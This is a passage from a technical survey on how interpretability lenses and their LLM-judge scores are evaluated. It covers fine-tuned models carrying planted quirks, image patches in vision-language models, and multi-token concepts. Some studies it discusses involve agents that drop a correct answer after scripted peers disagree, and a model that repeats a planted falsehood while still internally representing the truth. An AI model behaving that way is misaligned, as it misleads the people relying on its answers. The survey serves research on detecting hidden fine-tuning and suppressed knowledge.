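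Their score resembles that of Minder and colleagues, but it adds up the probabilities of relevant tokens instead of counting them. At each of 35 positions, a judge (Gemini 3 Flash) marks which of the top 100 tokens are relevant, and their total probability is then averaged over positions. The two methods can give very different results. In the Patchscope readout for the cat-loving model, the arrow copied from the prompt had 95 percent of the probability, while "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were all in the top ten. If those three were the only relevant tokens, 15 percent of the top 20 would be relevant, but their combined probability would be below 5 percent.

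The table gives the logit-lens scores for the models based on OLMo2-1B, an open model with 16 layers. Each score is the highest of those at layers 7, 14 and 15 (the last layer).

| Training | Cake | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, built in | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs, alone | 0.07% | 0.88% | 20.8% |
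| Conversations, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, alone | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | – |
| Documents, alone | 2.4% | 0.04% | – |

(The last two submarine models are missing because their ordinary answers already gave the quirk away.)

For submarines, the highest score is twenty times the lowest, although the models behave almost alike on military questions and the lens is the same. Building the quirk into the original training gives the lowest score for submarines but the highest for Italian food. The paper treats the Italian-food result as an exception to its finding that models trained this way are harder to interpret. That exception is doubtful because the 2.4 percent score comes from layer 7, where the paper elsewhere reports that every Italian-food model scores no higher than noise.

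The choice of layer matters as much as the training. The submarine model trained on conversations alone scores 68.7 percent at layer 15 but 0.3 percent at layer 14, the lowest of the five. Layer 15 is the last layer, so it isn't really intermediate. Without subtracting the original model, the layer 15 score falls to about 0.001 percent.

Szablewski and colleagues also tried the Jacobian lens, which recovered intermediate concepts best in Anthropic's tests. Its results looked similar to the logit lens's, but this was almost inevitable because they scored each lens by its best layer. The two lenses are identical at the last layer, where the logit lens scores highest for all five submarine models and the two cake models trained on documents. For those models, the Jacobian lens's best score therefore can't be lower than the logit lens's, except through noise in the judging. Only separate scores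 for layers 7 and 14 would show whether one lens works better on these models.

Scores depend on how the model was trained, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the lens is poor. The logit lens appears to barely work on the submarine model with built-in training, but it does impressively well on the model trained on conversations.

In other cases, the lens or the method does seem to be the problem. At layer 7, logit-lens scores were at or near the noise level for every model. Yet activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in plain English, performed well on differences from layer 7 and layer 14. So at least some layer-7 differences must contain information about the quirk that the logit lens doesn't turn into relevant tokens.

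Minder and colleagues found that adding even one unrelated text to the training data for every ten on the topic greatly reduced the relevant tokens. With equal amounts, their agent's average score was no longer above 2. Diff Mining still found relevant tokens in such mixtures, so fine-tuning had left a trace at least in the output. That trace may not have been legible at the middle layer, where Minder and colleagues looked.

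Szablewski and colleagues, by contrast, found that mixing did not reliably make quirks harder to find, possibly because they kept the strength of the quirk constant. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, mixing also weakened the false beliefs, most of all in a Llama model, so a lower score could partly reflect a weaker quirk.

### How reliable is the judge?

Every one of these scores depends on a language model's opinion of single tokens. Let t be the true share of relevant tokens, s the share of relevant tokens that the judge accepts, and f the share of irrelevant tokens that it also accepts. Then

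measured share = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Suppose a judge has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If 60 percent of the tokens are relevant, it labels 58 percent as relevant, which is close. If 10 percent are relevant, it labels 18 percent as relevant, and if none are, it still labels 10 percent as relevant. A judge can therefore be too inaccurate to measure a low share of relevant tokens even if it is accurate enough to measure a high one.

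Szablewski and colleagues checked Gemini 3 Flash against known labels on the related task of deciding whether a whole answer shows the quirk. Agreement beyond chance was 0.97 for both the cake facts and the submarines, but only 0.77 for the preference for Italian food. A preference is vaguer than a false fact, so it is harder to detect even in a full answer. These figures don't carry over to judging tokens, which is probably harder because a token like "high" comes with no context.

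Minder and colleagues found that using Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader made no credible difference to the grades for the agent's descriptions, and they conclude that the choice of grading models has little effect on their results overall. But the graders may share the same loose associations, so their agreement doesn't establish that people would agree with them. A better check would have several people mark a sample of tokens without knowing which model each came from. The sample should include lists from control vectors because people also find patterns in noise, as the annotators did in the study by Geva and colleagues.

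Minder and colleagues mention that the relevance scores for one unchanged base model varied slightly between experiments, which they attribute to noise from the judge. Averaging three shuffled orders, as Kocher and colleagues do, reduces this noise, by about 40 percent if the three runs err independently. It doesn't correct errors the judge makes every time, such as accepting "masterful" as a baking word.

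When the score is a sum of probabilities, the judge's decision about one token can change it greatly. In the cake model's Patchscope readout, "Culinary" had a probability of 52 percent and the Korean word for "you" had 40 percent. A judge who accepted both would give a score of at least 92 percent, while one who rejected "you" would give at most 60 percent.

The judge's scores also depend on how the topic is described. A judge given "cake baking" would accept "oven", one given "food" would also accept "pasta", and one given "baking at 450 degrees" might reject both. Minder and colleagues also provide a list of frequent tokens, which makes words from the training data more likely to count as relevant. For most of their models, the topic and the vocabulary of the data overlap, but the cat-loving model was trained on numbers. A readout full of digits would match that data and reveal nothing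 about cats, so whether the judge calls it relevant could depend on which part of the instructions it follows. Rescoring the same lists with broader and narrower descriptions would show how much the result depends on the wording.

Generic words are harder to deal with. Removing stopwords eliminates the worst of them but shrinks the denominator. If a list of 20 tokens has 6 relevant ones and 8 stopwords, removing the stopwords raises its score from 30 to 50 percent, so scores with and without this step aren't comparable. Stopword lists also leave out words like "technique" or "professional", which fit cake baking but also many other topics.

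Some topics also match tokens that a decoder produces anyway. Minder and colleagues excluded one model, trained on false facts about code comments, from their main relevance results because Patchscope returned many coding tokens at the very start of the text, which inflated the model's scores.

The most direct control is to judge a list of tokens against the wrong topic. Szablewski and colleagues apply each quirk's judge to the models trained on the other two quirks and use the results to estimate a noise level, which reflects both the judge's mistakes and words that fit more than one topic. Many of their logit-lens scores fell below this level. As with other control targets, a related topic makes a stricter test. A judge for Italian food could reasonably accept "recipe" or "oven" from a model trained on cake, but would find much less to accept from a model trained on submarines.

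## Image patches inside a language model: relatedness without a next word

A judge can score every readout from a fine-tuned model against that model's one topic, but when a language model takes a photograph as input, the right target varies across the picture. A separate network, the vision encoder, divides the picture into small squares, or patches, and turns each into a vector. A connector then maps these vectors into the language model's input space, and the model processes them like tokens placed before the text.

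Next-token agreement is of little use at these positions. The models trained for *LatentLens* learn only from the words of the caption, so nothing teaches them to predict anything in particular after a patch, though they still produce a next-token distribution there. In one picture, the logit lens returned "potato" at a patch showing the written word "couch". That is a good guess at the next word but a poor description of the patch, so one has to judge plausibility against the picture.

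### Matching patches to words in context

LatentLens compares image patches with stored hidden states from text instead of with the vocabulary rows. The researchers ran about 3 million short descriptions of parts of photographs through the language model and stored the hidden states of their tokens at eight layers. They kept up to 20 states per vocabulary token at each layer, about 2.5 million vectors in all. To decode a patch, they take its hidden state h at some layer and find the stored vectors r with the highest cos(h, r). Each match comes with a word and the phrase it appeared in, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

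Context matters because "stories" has a single row in the vocabulary, whether it means tales or floors, while its hidden state in a phrase about a building with many stories should be closer to "floors". A patch vector can also match a text vector from a different layer. Patch vectors at the input were mostly closest to text vectors from later layers, often layer 8 or 16, which helps explain why comparing patches with the input and output vocabularies works poorly.

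The paper compares LatentLens with the logit lens and with an embedding lens, which finds the closest rows of the input embedding matrix (the vectors that tokens start out with). The main tests cover nine models, made by joining each of three language models to each of three vision encoders. The researchers trained only the connector between the language model and the encoder, leaving both unchanged.

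### What counts as interpretable

The judge, GPT-5, receives the whole picture with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbors, a close-up of the box, and the lens's top five words. It can label a word concrete (visible in the box), abstract (an associated idea, activity or quality) or global (visible elsewhere in the picture). The patch counts as interpretable if at least one of the five words gets one of these labels.

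That rule is generous. If each word had a 10 percent chance of fitting by accident, independently of the others, a list of five would pass 41 percent of the time. Under the global label, a word also counts if it describes the photograph but not the patch. Between two thirds and three quarters of the accepted words were concrete, so most of the score doesn't depend on the global label, but the headline figures include all three labels.

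To check the judge, the researchers themselves labeled 1,020 lists from the three lenses. The judge's verdict matched the human majority in 84.4 percent of cases, and chance-corrected agreement was 0.68. Like the hand-checked translation grades, these figures don't measure how often the judge would pass an unrelated list.

### The same states through different lenses

The table gives the share of interpretable patches for the nine models, grouped by language model.

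| Lens | OLMo-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | 34–62% | 20–50% | under 20% |
| Logit lens, early layers | under 25% | under 25% | under 25% |
| Logit lens, late layers | 60–80% | much higher with only one of three encoders | much higher with two of three encoders |
| LatentLens, all layers | mostly 60–85%, some about 53% at the last layer | mostly 60–85% | mostly 60–85% |

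Each share at a given layer comes from 100 patches, so a figure of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. That margin is too wide to rank neighboring layers but easily narrow enough to distinguish the lenses.

The tuned lens didn't help in the earlier comparison of four of these models. The researchers trained it on about 1.15 million patch positions, so a lack of image data probably doesn't explain this. With OLMo and the CLIP encoder, the lens raised the share in the early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31, and the average fell from 34.3 to 25.2 percent. A likely reason is that the lens is trained to match the model's final output, which needn't describe the image at a patch position.

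The two methods differ most on Llama3 with the DINOv2 encoder, where 7.2 percent of patches were interpretable with the logit lens and 77.4 percent with LatentLens. The hidden states and the judge were the same, so the low score was mostly due to the logit lens. Someone who used only that method might have wrongly concluded that the states contain almost nothing that can be put into words.

LatentLens can fail in the same way. Its abstract claims that most patches are interpretable in every model and at every layer, but the paper also tests six finished models, and in two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, LatentLens finds only 33 to 35 percent of patches interpretable on average. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) retested LLaVA-NeXT-34B with a different lens and the same judge. The new lens scored 40.5 points higher than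 LatentLens, averaged over six layers, so much of the content that had seemed to be missing from the model was there, and LatentLens had failed to detect it.

Their verbalization lens starts from attention heads, the parts of an attention module that copy information between positions. The team put random words on photographs, had the models transcribe them, and picked the 10 percent of heads that contributed most to the right word. A head transforms whatever it copies by a fixed matrix. Adding up the matrices of the chosen heads gives a single matrix L, and the lens is

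q = softmax(W_U norm(L h))

Although the researchers selected these heads for reading written words, the lens also returns "cloud" for a patch of cloudy sky, even at the input layer.

### When there is nothing to decode

Some patches do seem to lack content, but a low lens score isn't enough to establish this. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, estimate that about 40 percent of the patch vectors entering a language model carry no information specific to the image. They call some of these vectors "sinks", which stay nearly the same across images, and others "dead", because they also receive little attention from the model.

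For one kind of sink, the team averaged the vectors within each of 1,000 images and compared the averages. The cosine similarity between images was always above 0.99. No lens can extract much about an image from a vector that hardly changes between images. Averaging hides small differences, but a second test doesn't depend on similarity. When Fan and colleagues removed the sinks from LLaVA-1.5-7B, its average benchmark score went from 52.7 to 52.8. They report that removing the dead vectors doesn't lower performance either.

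An embedding lens still returns tokens for the sinks, such as "igh" and "jav". These are meaningless, which is probably an accurate result for sinks. LatentLens finds 55 to 62 percent of patches interpretable in LLaVA-1.5-7B, close to the 60 percent that Fan and colleagues consider informative. Nobody has checked whether these are the same patches. Under the global label, a sink can count as interpretable if its nearest word happens to fit the photograph.

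### Does a store of phrases make matching easier?

A lens that searches millions of phrases might find something plausible for any patch, so its high scores could be misleading. In LatentLens, the researchers first showed the judge whole sentences, and it tended to find associations where there were none, which supports this worry. The worry applies less to the published scores, because for those the judge saw only the matched word and not the phrase around it.

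LatentLens still has two advantages. It completes fragments, turning "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry", while the other methods often return pieces of words. Its store also consists entirely of descriptions of photographs, whereas the logit lens can return any token in the vocabulary, and its readouts for patches include programming terms such as "UnitOfWork" and "classpath". A word picked at random from photo descriptions is much more likely to fit a photo than one picked from the whole vocabulary. Among the words LatentLens returned most often were "black", "white", "foreground" and "background", which fit many pictures.

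The size of the store doesn't seem to matter much. On three models, the average share was 71.6 percent with the full store, 67.3 percent with a random 1 percent of it and 58.4 percent with 0.1 percent. The smallest store holds only about 2,500 vectors, and it is a little surprising that so few can describe more than half of all patches. Either the lens finds broad matches easily or the judge accepts very general words, and a smaller sample of the same photo descriptions can't show which.

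A control could measure how often the judge accepts words by chance, by showing it the five words decoded from a different photograph or from a distant patch of the same one. *LatentLens* reports neither control, nor one with random vectors. Its closest substitute is a connector that had completed only 100 of its 12,000 training steps. With the same store and judge, about 12 percent of that connector's patches passed, which is good evidence that the judge doesn't accept just anything. However, a barely trained connector may put patches near odd words that seldom fit any photograph, so the chance rate for a list of common photo words could be higher.

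In another of the paper's tests, the researchers trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. The share of interpretable patches fell by 34 points but was still 38 percent, and the words that passed were a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some may have been correct readings, since the task required information about position. Still, a list can evidently pass without identifying anything in the patch.

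The verbalization lens provides better evidence that high scores under this judge don't require phrases. It returns single tokens from the full vocabulary, has no store of photo descriptions, and gets no help completing fragments. In a comparison by Feucht and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with LatentLens, it scored about as well as LatentLens or better on all four models.

As a control, Feucht and colleagues also compared photographs that contained an object with photographs that didn't, for about 50 kinds of object. They scored each photograph by the highest probability the lens gave the object's name at any patch. These scores separated the two groups almost perfectly across layers. The lens was much worse at locating the object, so the words it gives for a patch are only a rough guide to what that patch shows. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the overlap between the region it picked out and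 the object's true region averaged 0.19, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.17 for a lens made from random heads.

The phrases have had less testing than the words. LatentLens reports a manual check of 50 cases where the judge had accepted the top word. The words before it improved the description in 64 percent of cases, made no difference in 28 percent and were misleading in 8 percent. This sample leaves out patches where the top word was already wrong. A stricter test would pair each phrase with a random one containing the same word and have people choose the better description without knowing which came from the lens. The paper prints pairs like this as examples but doesn't score them.

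Another experiment suggests that the details of a phrase may not be literally accurate. The researchers had a language model rewrite phrases to bring them closer to the patch vector. "Shiny red apples with bright green leaves" became "colorful stamen against green leaves", which had a higher similarity to the vector. The rewrite kept the leaves but removed the apples, and a reader of the first phrase would have had no reason to trust one detail more than the other.

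### Colors and objects at different depths

A patch can show a plate, its color and its shape at once, and these need not become decodable together. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tested this on LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with about 6,000 photographs in which people had marked objects and their attributes. They use the logit lens but ignore whether a word reaches the top of the list. For a yellow car, they ask what share of the other color words rank below "yellow":

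score = (competing words ranked below the target) / (all competing words)

If "yellow" ranks above nine of ten other colors at a patch, the score is 0.9, even if all eleven words are thousands of places down the full list. The researchers average the scores over the patches inside the object's outline or box, then train a simple classifier on the averages from all layers to predict whether the object has that color.

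They measure success by AUC, the probability that an attribute the object has will score higher than one it lacks, so 0.5 is chance. For LLaVA, the AUC was 0.97 for color, 0.97 for material and 0.91 for shape. A method that scores each attribute by the highest probability assigned to its name reached only 0.79, 0.83 and 0.64. Both methods apply the logit lens to the same hidden states, so the gap comes from how they score the readout.

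They also compared patches inside the object with patches elsewhere in the same photograph, the wrong-patch control missing from LatentLens. Rankings of the object's name separated the two groups of patches with an AUC of 0.90 in LLaVA and 0.81 in Qwen.

The depth at which words become decodable varies with the model and the attribute. In Qwen, evidence for material is strong in early layers, while evidence for color and the object's name rises sharply near the end. In LLaVA, the object's name becomes decodable more gradually. In one LLaVA example, "plate", "white" and "round" appear only from the middle layers onward, whereas "hat" and "bowl" rank first in the earliest layers, before "red" and "glass".

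An attribute that appears late may have been in the state all along, in a form that the logit lens couldn't decode, because the verbalization lens can detect objects at the input layer of a later Qwen model. So the order in which attributes appear may not be the order in which the model recognizes them.

### Decodable, but does the model use it?

Veikherman and colleagues then looked at the models' wrong answers, such as calling a red traffic light green. Patches come before the question in the input, so their states can't contain anything copied from the answer options. In 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's, the classifiers still found evidence for both the object and the correct attribute.

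Because some of these detections could be false, the team added moderate noise to the object and recorded how often the evidence disappeared. They assume that the classifiers find no evidence at least as often when it is truly absent as when the picture is noisy. This gives lower bounds of 77.5 and 61.0 percent. The LLaVA bound holds if the classifiers give false alarms in no more than about 31 percent of cases where the evidence is absent. That seems reasonable but isn't guaranteed, since the rest of a scene can suggest an object's likely color.

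The strongest noise setting, which almost erased the object, reduced the detection rate for LLaVA's errors from 86.5 to 10.4 percent. The classifiers therefore relied mainly on the object's appearance rather than on the surrounding scene or the object's name in the question.

The researchers also tried to make the models use the evidence by increasing attention from text positions to the object's patches. This corrected 25.2 percent of errors where the classifiers had found the evidence and 12 percent where they hadn't. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors that should have been fixable remained. In Qwen, the color may become available too late, since only the attention modules in the remaining layers can carry it from the patch to the answer.

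Extra attention makes the whole region more influential, so it doesn't test any particular decoded word. Feucht and colleagues tested individual words with a swap like those used for the Jacobian lens. They replaced the "ant" direction with the "iPod" direction in Qwen3-VL-2B's patch states, and the model then described an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish resting on a plant stem.

*LatentLens* includes no such test, and its interpretability scores don't track how well the models describe pictures. When Llama3 was paired with DINOv2, 77.4 percent of patches were interpretable, but the caption score was 4.46 out of 10. With the SigLIP encoder, Llama3 had fewer interpretable patches, at 62.3 percent, but a higher caption score of 6.95.

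## Comparing scores across layers and models

The Jacobian lens scored 0.530 on two-step questions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and LatentLens found 77.4 percent of image patches interpretable in one version of Llama3. We can't use these figures to judge which readouts are more meaningful, because the first summarizes how highly a lens ranked one chosen token and the second is the share of patches where at least one of five words fits. The table lists the measures covered so far, the controls that studies used, and the easiest way to get an undeserved high score on each measure.

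| Measure | Target | Judge | Control | Typical way of being fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the output | The model's next-token distribution | Formula | Seldom any (a constant lens would do) | Learned token frequencies |
| Coherence of a word list | None | Readers or a formula | Random vectors | Related but irrelevant words |
| Probability of a translated meaning | The answer's meaning | Word list or LLM judge | The source-language word | Fragments that many words share |
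| pass@k for an intermediate concept | One token chosen in advance | Exact match | Other lenses only | Words that merely fit the topic |
| Silent arithmetic | A number in the calculation | Exact match or LLM judge | The list from another question | A judge that works out the number |
| Token categories in text diffusion | The final text | Program | None | Common words |
| Relevance to a fine-tuning topic | The topic | LLM judge | The original model, or another topic | Generic words |
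| Interpretable image patches | The picture around the patch | LLM judge | A barely trained connector | Words that fit most photographs |

Each of these measures has a chance rate, because some tokens will match any target and even random lists contain a few related words. The chance rate depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one token in five is relevant and the relevant tokens are scattered at random. The average share of relevant tokens is then 20 percent, but the chance of finding at least one is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵) in the top five and 99 percent in the top 20. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same rule, and even then the choice of layers or the model's vocabulary can change the result.

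### Which layers to read

In Sonnet 4.5, the advantage of one lens over another depends on depth. Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses at each layer. Up to about 33 percent depth, the three almost never share a top token. Between about 38 and 58 percent, the Jacobian lens starts to recover intermediate concepts that the logit lens mostly misses. From about 62 to 92 percent, the logit lens recovers them too, and its readouts move closer to the Jacobian lens's. In the last few layers, all three lenses show the model's next-token prediction. A comparison at 50 percent depth would show a large gap between the Jacobian and logit lenses, while one at the final layer would show no gap.

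The last layers also need a different target. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply. While it counted, "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked near the top of the Jacobian lens's readouts, and "halfway" and "done" tracked its progress. In the final few layers, the readout switched to the predicted next token. If the target is still introspection in those layers, plausibility drops and agreement rises, even though the lens is working properly. An average over all layers would combine scores that need different targets.

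The best-layer rule from the Jacobian lens tests also gives deeper models more chances of a false hit. If each layer had an independent 1 percent chance of a false hit, a 32-layer model would have a 28 percent chance of at least one, and an 80-layer model would have a 55 percent chance. Neighboring layers have similar readouts, so the real difference is smaller, but it still favors the deeper model.

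*Silent Dissent* averages over a chosen range of layers instead. It uses two-step facts, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. A model acting as an agent first answers correctly, then sees three scripted peers give the same wrong answer. For agents that switch to the peers' answer, the score is how often the Jacobian lens ranks the original intermediate entity (here, Spain) in the top k, minus the rate for a control entity of the same type. The researchers fixed the layers for each model using separate development data.

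| Model | Layers read | Relative depth | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 72–94% | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 81–86% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32, 34–40 of 42 | 76–95% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–23 of 32 | 53–72% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Layers at the same relative depth correspond only roughly across models. A layer at 60 percent of the model's depth would fall within the chosen range for Llama but outside it for the other three.

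The choice of layers can also matter more than the choice of model. For Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers' first rule selected only layer 62, where the score is 0.73 instead of 0.22. But the logit lens reads the entity about equally well at that layer, so the test would have shown little difference between the two lenses. The researchers therefore wrote a second rule that picks layers where the Jacobian lens beats the logit lens on the development data. This builds some of the Jacobian lens's advantage into the test, although the test used different entities. The comparison on Gemma is fairer because the researchers chose its layers without looking at the logit lens. The Jacobian lens scored 0.24 on Gemma and the logit lens 0.05, but this gap depends on the cut-off. Comparing ranks without a cut-off slightly favors the logit lens.

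The cut-off also affects the control. Qwen3.5-4B's score falls from 0.85 to 0.70 when the cut-off k rises from 100 to 500. A longer list contains the target at least as often, so the control's hit rate must have risen by at least 0.15.

Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8 percent of questions and the 27-billion-parameter model on 39 percent, so their scores come from different facts as well as different layers. The fourfold difference in scores therefore does not show that the smaller model retains the premise four times as well.

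### Subtracting the shared prediction

Choosing other layers doesn't remove the next-token prediction from a readout. *Contrastive Projection* tries to cancel it by running two closely matched prompts and decoding the difference between their hidden states at the same layer and position:

difference scores = W_U (h_1 − h_2)

The highest scores go to tokens predicted more strongly from the first prompt than from the second, and the lowest to tokens predicted more strongly from the second. If both prompts lead to the same next-token prediction, that prediction largely cancels out.

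The paper's main example uses Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on the prompts "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". At "Japan", the model predicts "is" for both prompts, and the ordinary logit lens also ranks "is" first for both. In the late layers, subtracting one prompt's state from the other's gives words related to the relation in the prompt. Capital minus currency gives "Location", "capitals" and "city", and currency minus capital gives "currencies", "denomination" and "pegged". One token later, at "is", the model predicts different words for the two prompts, and the same subtractions give candidate answers instead, with "Tokyo", "London" and "Paris" in one direction and "yen", "dollar" and "yuan" in the other.

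Small mismatches between the two prompts can obscure the readout. One pair contrasts reading a novel with watching a lecture. When both prompts end in "dull", the difference clearly shows both subjects from the middle layers onward, with words such as "novels" on one side and "lectures" on the other. When one ends in "dull" and the other in "boring", suffixes such as "ers" and "ly" dominate, and the subject appears only around layer 30 of 32. In another pair, "The hot dog was" against "The cold dog was", a food word is at rank 3 in layer 20 (counting the top token as 0), but changing "The" to lowercase in the second prompt moves the highest-ranked food word to rank 12.

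Subtraction also removes anything else the prompts share. Both questions mention Japan, so the difference can't show whether the state represents Japan. The result therefore depends on which second prompt the researcher picks. Subtraction could supplement a plausibility score but can't replace one.

Comparing models by their top tokens is risky. At the word "dog", the hot-dog contrast ranks "fried" first in Phi-2, but the best food word is at rank 17 in Pythia-1.4B and rank 60 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Averaging the contrast over five other phrases, including "angry dog" and "stray dog", brings the best food word to rank 3 in Pythia and rank 20 in Qwen. Yet a simple classifier trained on food and animal nouns labels "hot dog" as food with at least 99 percent probability in all three models. With a single pair, only Phi-2 would pass under pass@10, even though all three models make the distinction.

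The paper also compares five copies of Pythia-410M that differ only in their random starting weights. For contrasts such as "tomorrow" against "yesterday", the average overlap between two copies' top-ten lists was 0.08, where 1 means identical lists. But in all 20 combinations of copy and contrast, words for the right concept scored higher than words for its opposite. A fixed list of accepted tokens could therefore give these copies different scores for the same distinction. Scoring the target words against their opposites carries over better from one model to another.

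The paper gives no overall success rate for the method. It presents the most illustrative of several hundred readings, and coherence was judged by inspection.

### Concepts that take several tokens

The meaning of a rank depends on vocabulary size. The models in *Silent Dissent* have vocabularies of 128,256 to 262,144 tokens, while Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, has a vocabulary of 51,200. The top ten tokens are therefore about five times as large a share of Minerva's vocabulary as of the largest one.

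Scores depend partly on which concepts have their own token in a model's vocabulary. When Gurnee and colleagues ran the Jacobian lens on a transcript involving blackmail, it showed "black" and "ext". For a question whose intermediate concept was photosynthesis, its closest output was "phot". If such fragments were accepted as matches, "black" would count equally for blackmail and for a black hole.

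Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect of concept length using 126 multihop prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens. They counted how often the concept was in the top ten. The Jacobian lens did well on single-token concepts, but its performance fell sharply as concepts got longer. Averaging its scores over a word's tokens didn't help.

They also built a template lens, which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to it but stop just before it. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged the hidden states at the last position. The direction for word w is

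t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average state for the word and μ the average for the other words. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance Σ gives less weight to directions in which states vary a lot anyway, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The template lens did about equally well at every length, and only slightly worse than the Jacobian lens on single tokens. Swapping its directions also worked for longer names. Replacing the Tchaikovsky direction with the Beethoven direction in a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

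Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the answer in early layers. In the final layer, its top ten words included the word the model was about to write only 67 percent of the time. A few words also ranked near the top on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. Gurnee and colleagues filtered these words out, a fix they call effective but unprincipled. Control targets would show how much such words had raised a score.

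Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, generate candidate phrases for each prompt instead of using a fixed list. Their method, the Concept Lens, takes high-ranking tokens from the Jacobian lens or the R-lens and has the model complete each one into a phrase, given the original prompt. It then places each phrase in an unrelated prompt and extracts a direction for it from the hidden states that follow. Finally, it ranks the phrases alongside ordinary tokens by how well their directions match the hidden state being decoded. For a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, and the Concept Lens ranked "black hole" first.

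In the completion step, the model can infer a concept from the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models produced the whole concept 89.9 percent of the time. Only the ranking step tests the hidden state. To check that step, Gong and colleagues kept the candidate phrases fixed and replaced the hidden state with one from a paired prompt that had a different intermediate concept. The ranking shifted toward the paired concept, so the method responds to the hidden state.

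The researchers ran the same 2,400 prompts on five models. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the target was in the top ten in at least one layer of a range fixed in advance for each model. For the middle column, they added the target to the candidates.

| Model | Jacobian lens, full method | Jacobian lens, target supplied | R-lens, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 91.9 | 61.9 |
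| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4 | 90.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5 | 98.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1 | 80.2 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5 | 83.3 | 61.8 |

A low score on the full method doesn't necessarily mean that the state lacks the concept, because the score depends on whether the lens and the model propose the right phrase. With the Jacobian lens, Llama-3.3-70B ranks first on the full method but fourth when the target is supplied, while Qwen3-14B moves from fourth to first. The template lens averaged 21.7 percent on the same prompts, largely because its list contained only 25.7 percent of the targets, even after Gong and colleagues expanded it to 38,400 concepts. When the target was supplied, the template lens scored 67.5 to 80.8 percent.

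Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not represent the concepts the prompts imply. Qwen3.6-27B has the lowest scores in all three columns, and replacing one concept's direction with another's also worked least often in that model. The model may use these concepts less, or the extracted directions may fit it poorly.

### Four more hits on Minerva-7B

Two lenses applied to the same model share a vocabulary, but the difference between their results can still depend on a few prompts. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B on 25 facts, planting a falsehood about each in five ways, such as asking how many people live in "London, capital of France". The model accepted the falsehood on 29 of the 125 prompts. They called the truth suppressed if the correct word was still in the lens's top ten at any point between 61 and 94 percent of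 the model's depth.

The Jacobian lens flagged 25 suppressed prompts and the logit lens flagged 21. The four prompts that only the Jacobian lens flagged had the correct word at rank 8 or 9 with that lens and between 17 and 21 with the logit lens. With a cut-off of 25, both lenses would flag these four, and the Jacobian lens's lead would disappear.

Davide and Collovà used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts where the lenses disagree. All four disagreements favored the Jacobian lens. If each were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all four going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. They conclude that the test doesn't establish a difference. Six disagreements in the same direction would have been enough for the usual 5 percent threshold.

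The Jacobian lens also found more suppressed prompts than the logit lens in each of the four depth ranges examined. This adds little independent evidence, because all four counts come from the same 29 prompts. In the first 35 percent of the model, six prompts were flagged only by the Jacobian lens and four only by the logit lens.

Neither count subtracts a control. At 16 percent depth, the Jacobian lens already showed several competing painters for a question about the Mona Lisa. If Leonardo appears in a list with other painters, the lens may reflect the topic rather than the model's knowledge of who painted the Mona Lisa. Scoring an equally famous painter whom the prompt doesn't mention would help distinguish the two.

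Removing the planted falsehood's direction gave nearly the same result with either lens. By an automatic check, the correct word returned in 13 of the 25 prompts with the Jacobian lens's direction and in 12 with the logit lens's. On Claude models, however, Gurnee and colleagues found clearly larger effects from the Jacobian lens's directions. The interventions differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but we can't assume that an advantage on one model will hold on another.

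### Correcting for chance hits

Let s be the share of items where the target counts as a hit, and c the share where a control target does under the same rule. Suppose the lens really decodes the target in a share g of items, and in the rest the target appears by chance at rate c. Then

s = g + (1 − g) × c

Solving for g gives the corrected score:

g = (s − c) / (1 − c)

In a constructed example, model A scores 0.30 with a control score of 0.12, and model B scores 0.26 with a control score of 0.03. The corrected scores are 0.18/0.88, or 0.20, for A and 0.23/0.97, or 0.24, for B, so the correction puts B ahead of A.

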